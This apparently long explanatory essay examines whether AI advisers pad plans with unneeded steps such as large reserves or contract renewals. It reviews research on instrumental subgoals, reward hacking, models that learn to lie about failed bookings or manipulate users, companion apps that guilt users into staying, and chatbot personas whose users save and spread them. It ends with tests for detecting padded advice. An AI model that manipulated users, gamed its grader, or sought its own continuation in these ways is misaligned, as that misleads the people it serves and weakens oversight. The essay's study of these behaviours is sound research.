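None of the groups in InstrumentalEval covers raising money, winning over officials or renewing a contract, so the benchmark wouldn't detect an adviser that put a $5 million reserve in every plan. It mostly measures more alarming subgoals, many of which would serve an AI system but not its user.

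He et al. compared models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to models trained on human ratings. According to Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee's summary in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the models trained by reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, showed stronger tendencies towards instrumental goals. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, and convergent subgoals help with most things. If so, more reinforcement learning should produce more of them. But DeepSeek-R1 also differs from other companies' chatbots in its training text, size and safety training, and any of these could explain the difference.

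### One model at 16 points in its training

A better test follows a single model through its training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved during training. The developers first trained it on sample conversations, then used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model using pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the rewards come from automatic checks. The researchers gave the 76 scenarios to 16 saved versions, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

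| Saved version | Flagged answers (of 76) | Instrumental Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After sample conversations | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After preference optimisation | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22.4% to 43.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9.2% to 25.0% |
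| Final release | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during preference optimisation and early reinforcement learning, followed by a fall. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning started. The nine versions saved between steps 50 and 450 averaged 38.0%, almost exactly the rate after preference optimisation. Step 200 had the highest rate, but the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, so the peak may be mostly chance. Reinforcement learning seems to have had little effect on the rate for about 450 steps and then lowered it.

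The final drop is probably real, although the benchmark is small. Between the first version and the last, 13 scenarios went from flagged to unflagged and only 3 went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The researchers' own p-values were between 0.009 and 0.03. The size of the drop is less certain. The average score fell by about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224, while the Instrumental Rate fell by more than half because it depends only on which answers cross the 0.5 threshold. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only about 69% of the labels.

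Alparslan and colleagues then checked whether the wording of the prompts explained the pattern. Every version of the model answered the same scenarios, so wording alone can't explain differences in their scores, but training might have changed how strongly the model reacts to sinister language. They labelled 41 of the prompts as harmful in tone, and also marked those that served a social good or treated people as obstacles. Together, these labels explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, and the effect of a harmful tone changed direction several times during training.

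A further check removed from the scores any simple pattern that distinguished the harmful prompts. Every version's average score stayed the same to three decimal places. This match in all 16 cases may just mean that the procedure leaves averages unchanged by design, so the check adds little.

The length limit might matter more. The researchers cut each answer off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and this model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If reinforcement learning made the reasoning longer, the later versions may have run out of space more often before they proposed anything, which would leave the judge less to flag.

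The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, OLMo-3-32B-Think, from 35.5% (27 flagged answers) after the sample conversations to 22.4% (17) at the end of training. The researchers didn't test the versions in between, so it's unknown whether the 32B model also had the earlier rise seen in the 7B model.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

These results count against the simple rule that reinforcement learning by its nature raises instrumental content, since about a thousand further steps of it pushed the rate below its starting point. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewards from a program that checks sums or code give a model hardly any direct incentive to acquire resources, avoid shutdown or deceive anyone. Training on such rewards may concentrate the model on the kinds of reasoning that solve maths problems and make other kinds of answer rarer.

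They also warn against taking their result as evidence that such training is safe, and other work supports the warning. Højmark, Scheurer and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained these versions on invented documents that changed what the model believed its grader would reward, so that this conflicted with what the user or developer wanted. The versions often chose what they believed the grader would reward, and this tendency grew over the run.

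The two results are compatible because a model can become both less likely to write about evading shutdown and more likely to write what its grader favors. For an adviser, the second change may matter more. If the model has learned that graders favor plans with large reserves, a stronger tendency to please them will lead it to recommend larger reserves, even though it never writes anything InstrumentalEval would flag.

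The reward can also have unintended faults. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in four training environments with built-in loopholes, such as a score field that the model could change. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, sometimes while their scores on the intended task held steady or improved, so a developer who watched only those scores could miss the change. What the models learned carried over to other settings only to a limited extent.

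### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early experiment on how an adviser's advice changes when users reward it. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by language models.

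One of the four settings Williams and colleagues tested involved advice that people then act on. An unsure user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it does show a chatbot learning to raise its score by changing what users do.

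In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs. The researchers made only 2% of the users gullible enough to reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Someone checking a random sample of its conversations would have seen very little wrong.

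The remedies worked only in part. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, made little difference to the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another model filter out bad conversations before training. In a booking task, the unfiltered chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

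These experiments had no human participants, and none of the settings involved recommending money, influence or a renewed contract. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found similar but milder problems using human annotators. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how training on approval can go wrong, but little about how often it does with paying customers.

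Hahm and colleagues later showed how content can spread even when raters don't want it. They trained a model to include a bias, which in their main example was mentioning AI, in its better answers but not in its worse ones. Raters preferred the better answers, and the comparisons didn't record why. In a survey, people chose a biased answer over an unbiased one in 36% of the pairs, and an unbiased answer over a biased one in 1.3%.

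In one version of the experiment, 45% of the model's answers were biased to begin with. When a reward model trained on such comparisons picked the best of 16 answers, 97% of its picks were biased. The same kind of selection amplified all nine biases the researchers planted in other models, including self-preservation, asking for more resources, and improving the model's own reasoning. When they made the biased and unbiased answers equally good, the effect disappeared.

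This might explain why OLMo-3's rate rose during preference optimisation. If raters preferred more detailed answers, and those answers more often contained steps that the judge flags, the training would have favoured both. Similarly, a model could learn to recommend reserve funds without any rater wanting one, if better plans tend to include them. But Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias themselves, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

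### The effect of one instruction

Prompting can change the Instrumental Rate far more than training did for OLMo-3. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on every InstrumentalEval prompt with each of two short endings, one encouraging the behaviors the benchmark measures and one forbidding them. GPT-5.2 was the judge. The 30B Instruct model's rate was 81.69% with the encouraging ending and 2.82% with the forbidding one.

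| Qwen3-30B version | Rate, encouraging ending | Rate, forbidding ending | Refusals, forbidding ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (text prediction only) | 60.0% | 25.4% | 2.8% |
| Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 21.1% |

The Instruct model's percentages match 58 and 2 flagged answers out of 71, although the benchmark has 76 scenarios. Refusals explain only a small part of the difference between the two counts, since the model also refused 12.7% of the time with the encouraging ending. It usually did the task and left out the flagged behaviour.

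The base model, which was not trained on sample conversations, was harder to steer in both directions. It still wrote flagged answers a quarter of the time when the prompt forbade them. With the forbidding ending, Hoscilowicz found a lower rate in the larger Instruct model (2.8%) than in the smaller one (4.2%), but the difference is one answer, and he advises against reading much into differences of a few points.

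He compared the two endings only with each other, not with the plain prompts, so we can't tell how much of the 79-point gap came from encouraging the behaviour and how much from forbidding it.

Even so, the size of the gap limits what anyone can conclude from a single Instrumental Rate. Someone who compared two models using slightly different prompts might be measuring the difference between the prompts. The gap also means that an adviser's plans depend on the standing instructions written by the company running it, which the director normally can't see. Hoscilowicz is mainly worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download, because if a model is easy to steer, a malicious user can bring out the behaviour just as a careful developer can suppress it.

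### Chimpanzees and cues

A model that behaves badly when told to may only be following instructions. This is one of the main criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), in which Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

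The ape researchers had some striking stories, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. When he reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest sentence, 16 signs long, was a repeated request for an orange.

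Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the scheming research:

- Much of the evidence is anecdotal.
- Many studies lack a hypothesis or a proper control condition.
- Researchers haven't said clearly what would count as scheming.
- They describe the results in terms of what a model wants or pretends, which the evidence often doesn't justify.

In one thought experiment that shows why controls matter, a model is told to recommend dessert A but also that dessert B is better. If it sometimes recommends B, nobody worries. Researchers who give a model conflicting instructions about finishing its work and shutting down may be seeing the same inconsistency and interpreting it in a more frightening way.

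InstrumentalEval does well on the first criticism because it reports rates over a fixed set of scenarios, but it does worse on the others. The climate conference prompt asks the model to describe its planned actions, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", and then asks whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model that answers the question will list steps that people might not notice, and the judge may flag the answer as deceptive. A good control would be the same conference scenario without those questions.

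Summerfield and colleagues grant that their analogy breaks down because AI systems, unlike the chimpanzees, are improving quickly. They also argue that a model that can scheme but only does so on instruction is a lesser worry, since people can tell it what to do. The low rates Hoscilowicz found with the forbidding ending support this. But the argument is less reassuring for an adviser than for an agent, because clients may not think through what they are asking for, as with the laboratory that kept asking for a plan more likely to succeed.

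### How close this comes to a client's plan

The behaviour becomes rare when researchers remove most of the cues. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a realistic Linux computer and gave them ordinary maintenance work, such as setting up remote logins. Each job had a harmless solution but also gave the model chances to gain lasting access or extra permissions. Out of 2,800 tasks, the judge flagged 51, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from 0% to about 5.6% across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate because it often started on later jobs before anyone had assigned them, which the researchers attributed partly to confusion. When they told the same model to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so the low rates aren't due to the judge failing to recognise the behaviour.

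The researchers scored refusals to stop work separately. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the security alerts that told it to abandon its task, arguing that they were probably an attacker's trick. Including those refusals would have changed that model's results substantially, so such rates depend heavily on what researchers decide to count.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) used realistic tasks that gave models little encouragement to behave instrumentally, and found such behaviour in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Raising the stakes made almost no difference. When the researchers still permitted an instrumental step but made it useless for the task, the rate fell by 7.6 percentage points. This fits the idea that models take these steps largely because the steps help with the task.

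These two studies measured what agents do, so they don't show how often an adviser would recommend such steps. InstrumentalEval is closer in one respect, because its models only write text, as an adviser does. But its prompts usually put the model in charge, with its own position at risk. The vaccination plan is for the charity, so an adviser that wrote about copying itself to another server would not be answering the director's question.

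So she can't tell from the 46.1% or the 11.8% how likely her plan is to contain a step she doesn't need. The changes in the rate are more useful than its level, because they show that training on preferences and training on checkable answers can affect the same model differently, and that a sentence in the prompt can outweigh both. I expect these broad effects to carry over to real plans, but their direction might not. For example, maths training may stop a model from talking about shutdown without changing its tendency to recommend reserves.

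Researchers could test this more directly by giving the director's request to every saved version of OLMo-3 and recording how far each recommended reserve exceeds what the charity needs.

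## Observation: do people act on such advice?

The subgoals in an AI adviser's plans, such as building a $5 million reserve, have an effect only if people ask for plans and carry them out. When the advice is to keep using the adviser, it also matters whether the adviser gains if people follow it. There is good evidence that people ask for plans, and fair evidence that they follow advice about everyday personal matters. The evidence that the adviser gains comes mostly from companion apps and from users who had grown attached to a chatbot, and it is often unclear whether the chatbot had recommended anything.

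### Asking

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 10% of the world's population now uses language models regularly, and that up to 20% of those users ask them for personal advice on subjects like health, careers and relationships. If both upper limits are right, that is about 160 million people. The figures don't show how many people ask on behalf of a charity or a company.

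In *When AI Gives Advice*, which covers two studies with 210 participants in total, experts compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall, and on effectiveness, warmth and their willingness to seek advice from the same source again. Many people will therefore return to an AI adviser simply because its advice was good, so continued use by itself doesn't show that the adviser encouraged it.

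### Following

Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial in July 2025 with a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants in eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth discussed hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the researchers had told the model to put extra emphasis on safety, give concrete actions, or use personal information about the participant. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 participants answered questions about whether they had followed the advice.

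In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said that they had. In the hobby group, 59.5% said so, since the chatbot made suggestions there too.

The hobby group makes the first figure harder to interpret. Hobby suggestions may be easy to take up, and people may also tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether they followed advice. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought was expected. Someone who tried one of six suggestions could also truthfully say yes.

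A high rate of following advice also doesn't show how much the advice changed people's decisions. Suppose 70% of charity directors would renew their adviser's contract if the plan didn't mention renewal, and 76% would if the plan recommended it. Then 76% would follow the recommendation, but it would change the decision of only 6 in 100. The trial randomised what people talked about, not which steps the model recommended, so it can't measure this effect.

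More worryingly, people didn't seem to become more careful when the advice was more consequential. A language model graded the main piece of advice in each conversation by how much was at stake, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, with rates above 60% even in the top categories. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. But the researchers didn't assign the stakes at random, and they note that most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems. These differ from decisions like committing $5 million, which few people can make on their own after a 20-minute chat.

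Giving the model personal information raised the rate at which people followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is small, but the information came from only a few questionnaires, and an adviser in the second year of a contract would know far more about the charity. People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, though this is only a correlation.

Following the advice didn't bring lasting benefits that the trial could detect. Participants who had discussed a problem felt worse just after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Those who followed advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Well-being after three weeks is a poor measure of some advice, since someone who applied for a better job might not have had an interview yet.

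People do take some account of the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if the researchers had given bad justifications for it. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the UK and US worked through four scenarios built around known biases, including the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. Some had no AI, some could click for its advice, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI could make people's decisions less biased, but how much depended on its design and on the bias. Neither effect would do much to protect the director, because "so that the plan can adapt as new coverage data come in" is a good justification for renewing.

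### Handing over the decision

A trial can only show what people do when researchers ask them to have a conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what people had already done, using 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. One model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

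- Could the conversation leave the user with false beliefs?
- Is the user leaving moral judgements to the AI?
- Is the user handing over decisions or actions that should express the user's own values?

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

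Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with people's and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases.

The summaries of the severe conversations contain the most direct evidence of people following advice. Users asked what to write to someone they were dating, and the model gave them the exact words, sometimes with emojis and the number of hours to wait. They answered with things like "I'll send this" and came back for the next step. Others asked for business, medical or financial plans and reported back for further instructions.

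The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users had adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, or about 270, a user had done something that went against their own values. Some had sent a message the model wrote and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because the method examines each conversation separately and so misses anyone who followed the advice, regretted it and never mentioned it. The study also covers only one company's users.

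For convergent subgoals, a bigger problem than these gaps is that none of the three scales measures whether a plan tells people to gather money or influence. If the director calmly asked for a vaccination plan, received one with a $5 million reserve and thanked the model, the rating would probably be "none". Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example is sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. By that definition, a charity that stopped training its own analysts might not count as disempowered either. The low rates are therefore almost no evidence of how often real plans contain steps like these, but the same method could measure this if it included questions about them.

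Users seemed to like many of the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe scores received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was far below average in conversations where users had come to regret an action, which fits the earlier argument that users give their approval too early for it to reflect results. On 360 test prompts, however, the reward model Anthropic used for training neither favoured nor discouraged such answers by much, so training doesn't necessarily reinforce what users like in the moment.

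Sharma and colleagues also found a group of users who consulted the model compulsively, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Some of them avoided other sources of help, against the model's advice, and became more dependent on the model as a result.

### One more message before you go

Companion apps are a clearer example of software that tries to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They first checked that people do say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was higher in longer conversations.

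The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the reply. The companions answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something interesting the user would miss.

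These tactics worked, at least for a few minutes. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it. A company that counted only messages would therefore keep tactics that it might drop if it counted subscriptions a year later.

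Of all the evidence on real products, this comes closest to a chatbot asking for its own continued use, but the cause of the behaviour is unclear. The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so a company might have written the clinging behaviour into its standing instructions or rewarded it in training. A model that plays a devoted partner might also produce it unprompted, because devoted partners in fiction often beg people to stay. The audit records only the replies, so it can't separate these causes. An adviser's plan that recommends a renewal also differs from "please don't leave" because it gives the director a reason she can assess.

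Whether people benefit from staying depends partly on the product. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a randomised experiment, run with 625 people between May and July 2026, on giving up AI assistants for two weeks. The title states the main result. But the researchers recruited people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who relied on it most. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), in contrast, found that students in a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, did better on some measures of positive mood. Flourish was also one of the six apps in the farewell audit, where De Freitas and colleagues included it because they expected it not to manipulate people who said goodbye. Continued use may therefore help the user, the company or both, and the amount of use doesn't show which.

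### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed access to it. A large number of users protested to keep GPT-4o, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The protest helped keep the model available for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

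Any agent with a survival subgoal would want this outcome, and GPT-4o couldn't have achieved it alone. Did GPT-4o ask its users to do this, or did they do it simply because they liked the model?

Academic studies of the campaign mostly support the second explanation. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 X posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a smaller OpenAI model to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Users valued the relationships and ways of working they had developed with GPT-4o over a long time. They also doubted that its replacement was good enough and that OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

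*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found a similar mixture. Some users had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them. One wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Others complained that they had paid for a choice of tools and OpenAI had taken it away. Only 41.2% of the posts matched any of the themes the researchers looked for, so other motives may have driven the rest of the campaign.

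*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) puts more weight on attachment. Users called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". The paper attributes this to grief rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. This contrast may be too sharp, since a customer whose business depended on GPT-4o could be upset and also right about the new model. In *When AI Gives Advice*, GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so some people who preferred its advice were judging it well.

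People may oppose a model's retirement even if the model never asked them to. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, customers protested until the company brought back the old one. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. Training on users' approval could produce such a model without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. If a company avoids retiring models that people are fond of, those models will last longer than others, even if they never mention their own future.

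A better test would examine the conversations of a random sample of the people who campaigned, checking whether GPT-4o or the user first brought up the model's removal and whether GPT-4o then suggested doing something about it. The published studies couldn't do this because they relied on public posts.

### Users who spread a chatbot's text

In other cases the chatbot clearly had more influence on what its users did. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, searched through hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and recorded 115 cases, most of which had started with GPT-4o from April 2025 onwards. Typically, a user comes to believe that the chatbot has woken up as a particular persona. The user posts an introduction on its behalf, then more and more text that it wrote, until almost nothing on the account is the user's own. Lopez calls these Spiral Personas because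 spirals recur in the texts as a symbol of self-awareness and growth.

The users did a great deal of work for them:

- They published "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.
- They saved "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it later, often on another company's model.
- They wrote manifestos with their chatbots, some of them openly meant to end up in the training text of future models.
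- They set up websites and forums, and campaigned for AI rights.

These projects look much like the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. Saving a persona lets it survive and keep its character on a new model, and a forum gives it influence.

It is much harder to tell where the projects came from. Lopez thinks the persona often drives them. She reports that the idea of moving to another company's model frequently seemed to come from the chatbot, and that users with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes. Some were upset to find that others had the same "insights", which suggests they hadn't copied each other. But copies of one model will give similar answers to similar questions even if the model has no goal. Many users had also begun with a seed prompt, so they had asked for a persona of this kind. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and got one about half the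 time.

Her readers disputed the word "parasitic". One suggested that users who believe a chatbot is conscious are giving what they see as humanitarian aid, which would be misguided but voluntary. Lopez replied that the chatbot had also planted and reinforced an inflated sense of self-importance that motivated them. Others compared the texts to chain letters. Of the many strange texts chatbots write, those that tell readers to pass them on are more likely to spread. This would explain the seeds without assuming that the model intends anything, and it fits Lopez's remark that real parasites don't plan either. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict. This is useful because so far people have mainly used the comparison to describe cases they had already found.

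The chain-letter explanation is also a reason the 115 cases can't be used to estimate how often chatbots recommend such projects. Lopez could only find users who posted. If a thousand chatbots wrote mystical text and ten of them suggested sharing it, Reddit would mostly contain text from those ten. She guesses that there are between about 2,000 and tens of thousands of cases in total. Even 20,000 would be about one in 10,000 of the 190 million people she estimates use ChatGPT each day.

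Sharma and colleagues' data provide some support, from a sample not chosen for this purpose. Some Claude users with strong emotional attachments had created "memory files" and other systems to preserve the AI's identity between conversations. According to the researchers' summary, the users built these themselves. These are roughly what Lopez calls spores, and attachment seems enough to explain them.

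One reader of Lopez's post reported that whenever the abilities of language models came up, Claude was especially supportive of longer memory and better continuity between sessions. This is one person's impression, and users want longer memory too. But a mild preference like this in sensible technical advice, if real, would be far more common than mystical manifestos and far harder to notice.

### What a study of organisations would record

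These studies all concern individuals, and none follows an organisation to see whether it gained money, influence or computing power by acting on an AI's advice. Organisations may not behave as the participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial did. The charity director would have to persuade her board to approve a large reserve and donors to pay for it, and any of them could refuse. But a plan with a board's approval may continue for years after people have forgotten that an AI suggested it.

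A trial of nutrition advice suggests how to avoid relying on people's memories. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), 81 of 87 participants completed seven weeks in which they logged their meals every day and talked to a chatbot at least five times a week. The researchers could then compare the first and last weeks of the log. An organisation already keeps similar records, such as accounts, contracts and minutes. For each charity, a study would need to collect:

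- the director's request, the adviser's standing instructions and the full text of the plan;
- which steps the director proposed, which ones the board approved, and why it rejected the others;
- each year's reserves, spending on AI, and staff hours spent reading the coverage data;
- meetings with officials and any new permissions that resulted;
- the vaccination rate at the end.

Researchers could give every charity a plan and include the renewal step in a randomly chosen half of the plans. The difference in renewals between the two groups would be the effect of the recommendation. Comparing charities that use an AI adviser with those that don't would be misleading, because a charity that is already growing is more likely to buy one.

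This study is feasible but would have to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of charities would renew without the recommendation and 76% with it, which is about the gap between the hobby and advice groups in the UK trial. The study would need about 130 charities in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true effect were half as large, it would need about 560 in each half. The researchers could also only randomise steps whose value was in doubt, because it would be wrong to withhold a step that a charity badly needed.

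AI companies could do a rougher version much sooner, because they hold both the conversations and the billing records. They could compare customers whose adviser recommended a larger subscription with similar customers who asked for similar plans but got no such recommendation, and check whether the first group was more likely to buy one within the next few months.

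## Detection: telling a needed step from an unneeded one

Even a complete record of how a charity carried out its adviser's plan wouldn't show whether the plan's steps were needed. The plan might include raising money, winning the health ministry's trust, buying a data platform and renewing the adviser's contract, but sound plans often include the same steps. Suppose 95 of every 100 sound plans for similar projects include fundraising, as do 99 of every 100 plans padded with unneeded steps. Finding a fundraising step should then hardly change the charity director's opinion of the plan, because the step is only about 4% more common in padded plans.

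So she has to find out whether her goal requires the step at the recommended size and, if it doesn't, whether the step came from a habit or from the adviser's own interest. She could try leaving the step out, shrinking the goal, changing who benefits, or replacing the adviser's estimate with outside data.

### Necessity: leaving the step out

The director asks for the best plan that raises no money, and for its chance of success. Suppose the adviser gives that plan 0.30 and a plan that raises $900,000 0.70. The goal clearly needs the money. She then compares the $900,000 plan with the one that builds a $5 million reserve, which the adviser puts at 0.71. The extra $4.1 million adds one percentage point to the chance of success, and she can decide whether that is worth it.

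She has to ask for a new plan each time, because if she only deleted the renewal from the old one, nobody would be left to read the coverage data and the renewal would look essential. A new plan could include training two of her staff to read the data, as plan A did in the earlier example.

Two steps that can replace each other may each look unneeded when tested alone. Suppose the plan includes both a reserve and a bank credit line, and either would cover the charity's expenses if a grant came late. Removing either one makes no difference, but if the director removed both, the charity could run out of money in the second year. She should therefore remove one step at a time and test the rest again after each removal.

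The bigger problem is that the adviser supplies both estimates. If it overrates plans that rely on AI, it will sincerely report that the consultations are worth paying for. It can also mislead her with accurate estimates. If it searches poorly for a plan without the step, it will find a weak alternative and correctly give it a low estimate.

The director can reduce this problem by having her staff write the plan without the step, then having a model from another company estimate both plans' chances of success without knowing who wrote them. That model has no stake in the contract, but it may share the first one's biases. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated pay for AI jobs by more than they did for matched non-AI jobs, so changing supplier wouldn't remove a general bias in favor of AI.

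### Scale: shrinking the goal

Bostrom's paperclip maker needed only 32 paperclips but never stopped gathering resources, which suggests another test. If the goal explains how much money a plan calls for, a smaller goal should need less.

The director asks for plans to reach 85%, 90% and 95% coverage, each in a separate conversation so that the adviser doesn't base one answer on another. She works out a rough cost for each target from her own estimate of $900,000 for reaching 95%. The last three columns show how much money three invented advisers might tell her to raise.

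| Target | Cost of the extra vaccinations over three years | Adviser that adds a $200,000 cold store | Adviser that always says $5 million | Adviser that multiplies the cost by about 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | $5 million | $1.7 million |
| 90% | $0.6 million | $0.8 million | $5 million | $3.3 million |
| 95% | $0.9 million | $1.1 million | $5 million | $5 million |

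The adviser that always recommends $5 million is easy to catch because its figure doesn't depend on the goal. Shrinking the goal doesn't expose the adviser that multiplies the cost, because the reserve it recommends shrinks in proportion. The director could catch it by comparing each figure with the cost, but only because she has a cost estimate from another source.

An unpadded plan can also shrink only a little when its goal is reduced. A charity needs somewhere cold to keep vaccines however few children it vaccinates, and this fixed cost looks like padding when the goal is small. The cost per child may also rise as teams reach more remote villages, so an unpadded estimate for 95% could be well above three times the estimate for 85%.

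Shortening the job tests whether it requires the continued use an adviser recommends. If the director asks for help printing 500 vaccination cards by Friday and the adviser still proposes a three-year contract, the printing job can't be the reason for that proposal.

Scale has one advantage over necessity, which is that she only needs amounts from the adviser. She doesn't have to trust its probabilities.

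### Role reversal: changing who benefits

Migliarini and colleagues had each model judge the same software upgrade both in the role of the system in use and in the role of its proposed replacement. The director can do something similar by asking the adviser, in separate conversations, who should read the coverage data in the second and third years. In some she says the adviser would get the work and in others that a rival would, while the charity's needs stay the same.

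One pair of answers isn't enough to show bias, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it recommends a three-year contract in 14 of 20 conversations when it would get the work, and in 7 of 20 when the rival would. Even if the model had no bias, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

This test detects only advice that depends on the adviser's own benefit. If the adviser always recommends a three-year contract, whoever gets the work, its answers will match even if the contract is unneeded. The test would also miss the $5 million reserve unless some of that money would go to the adviser.

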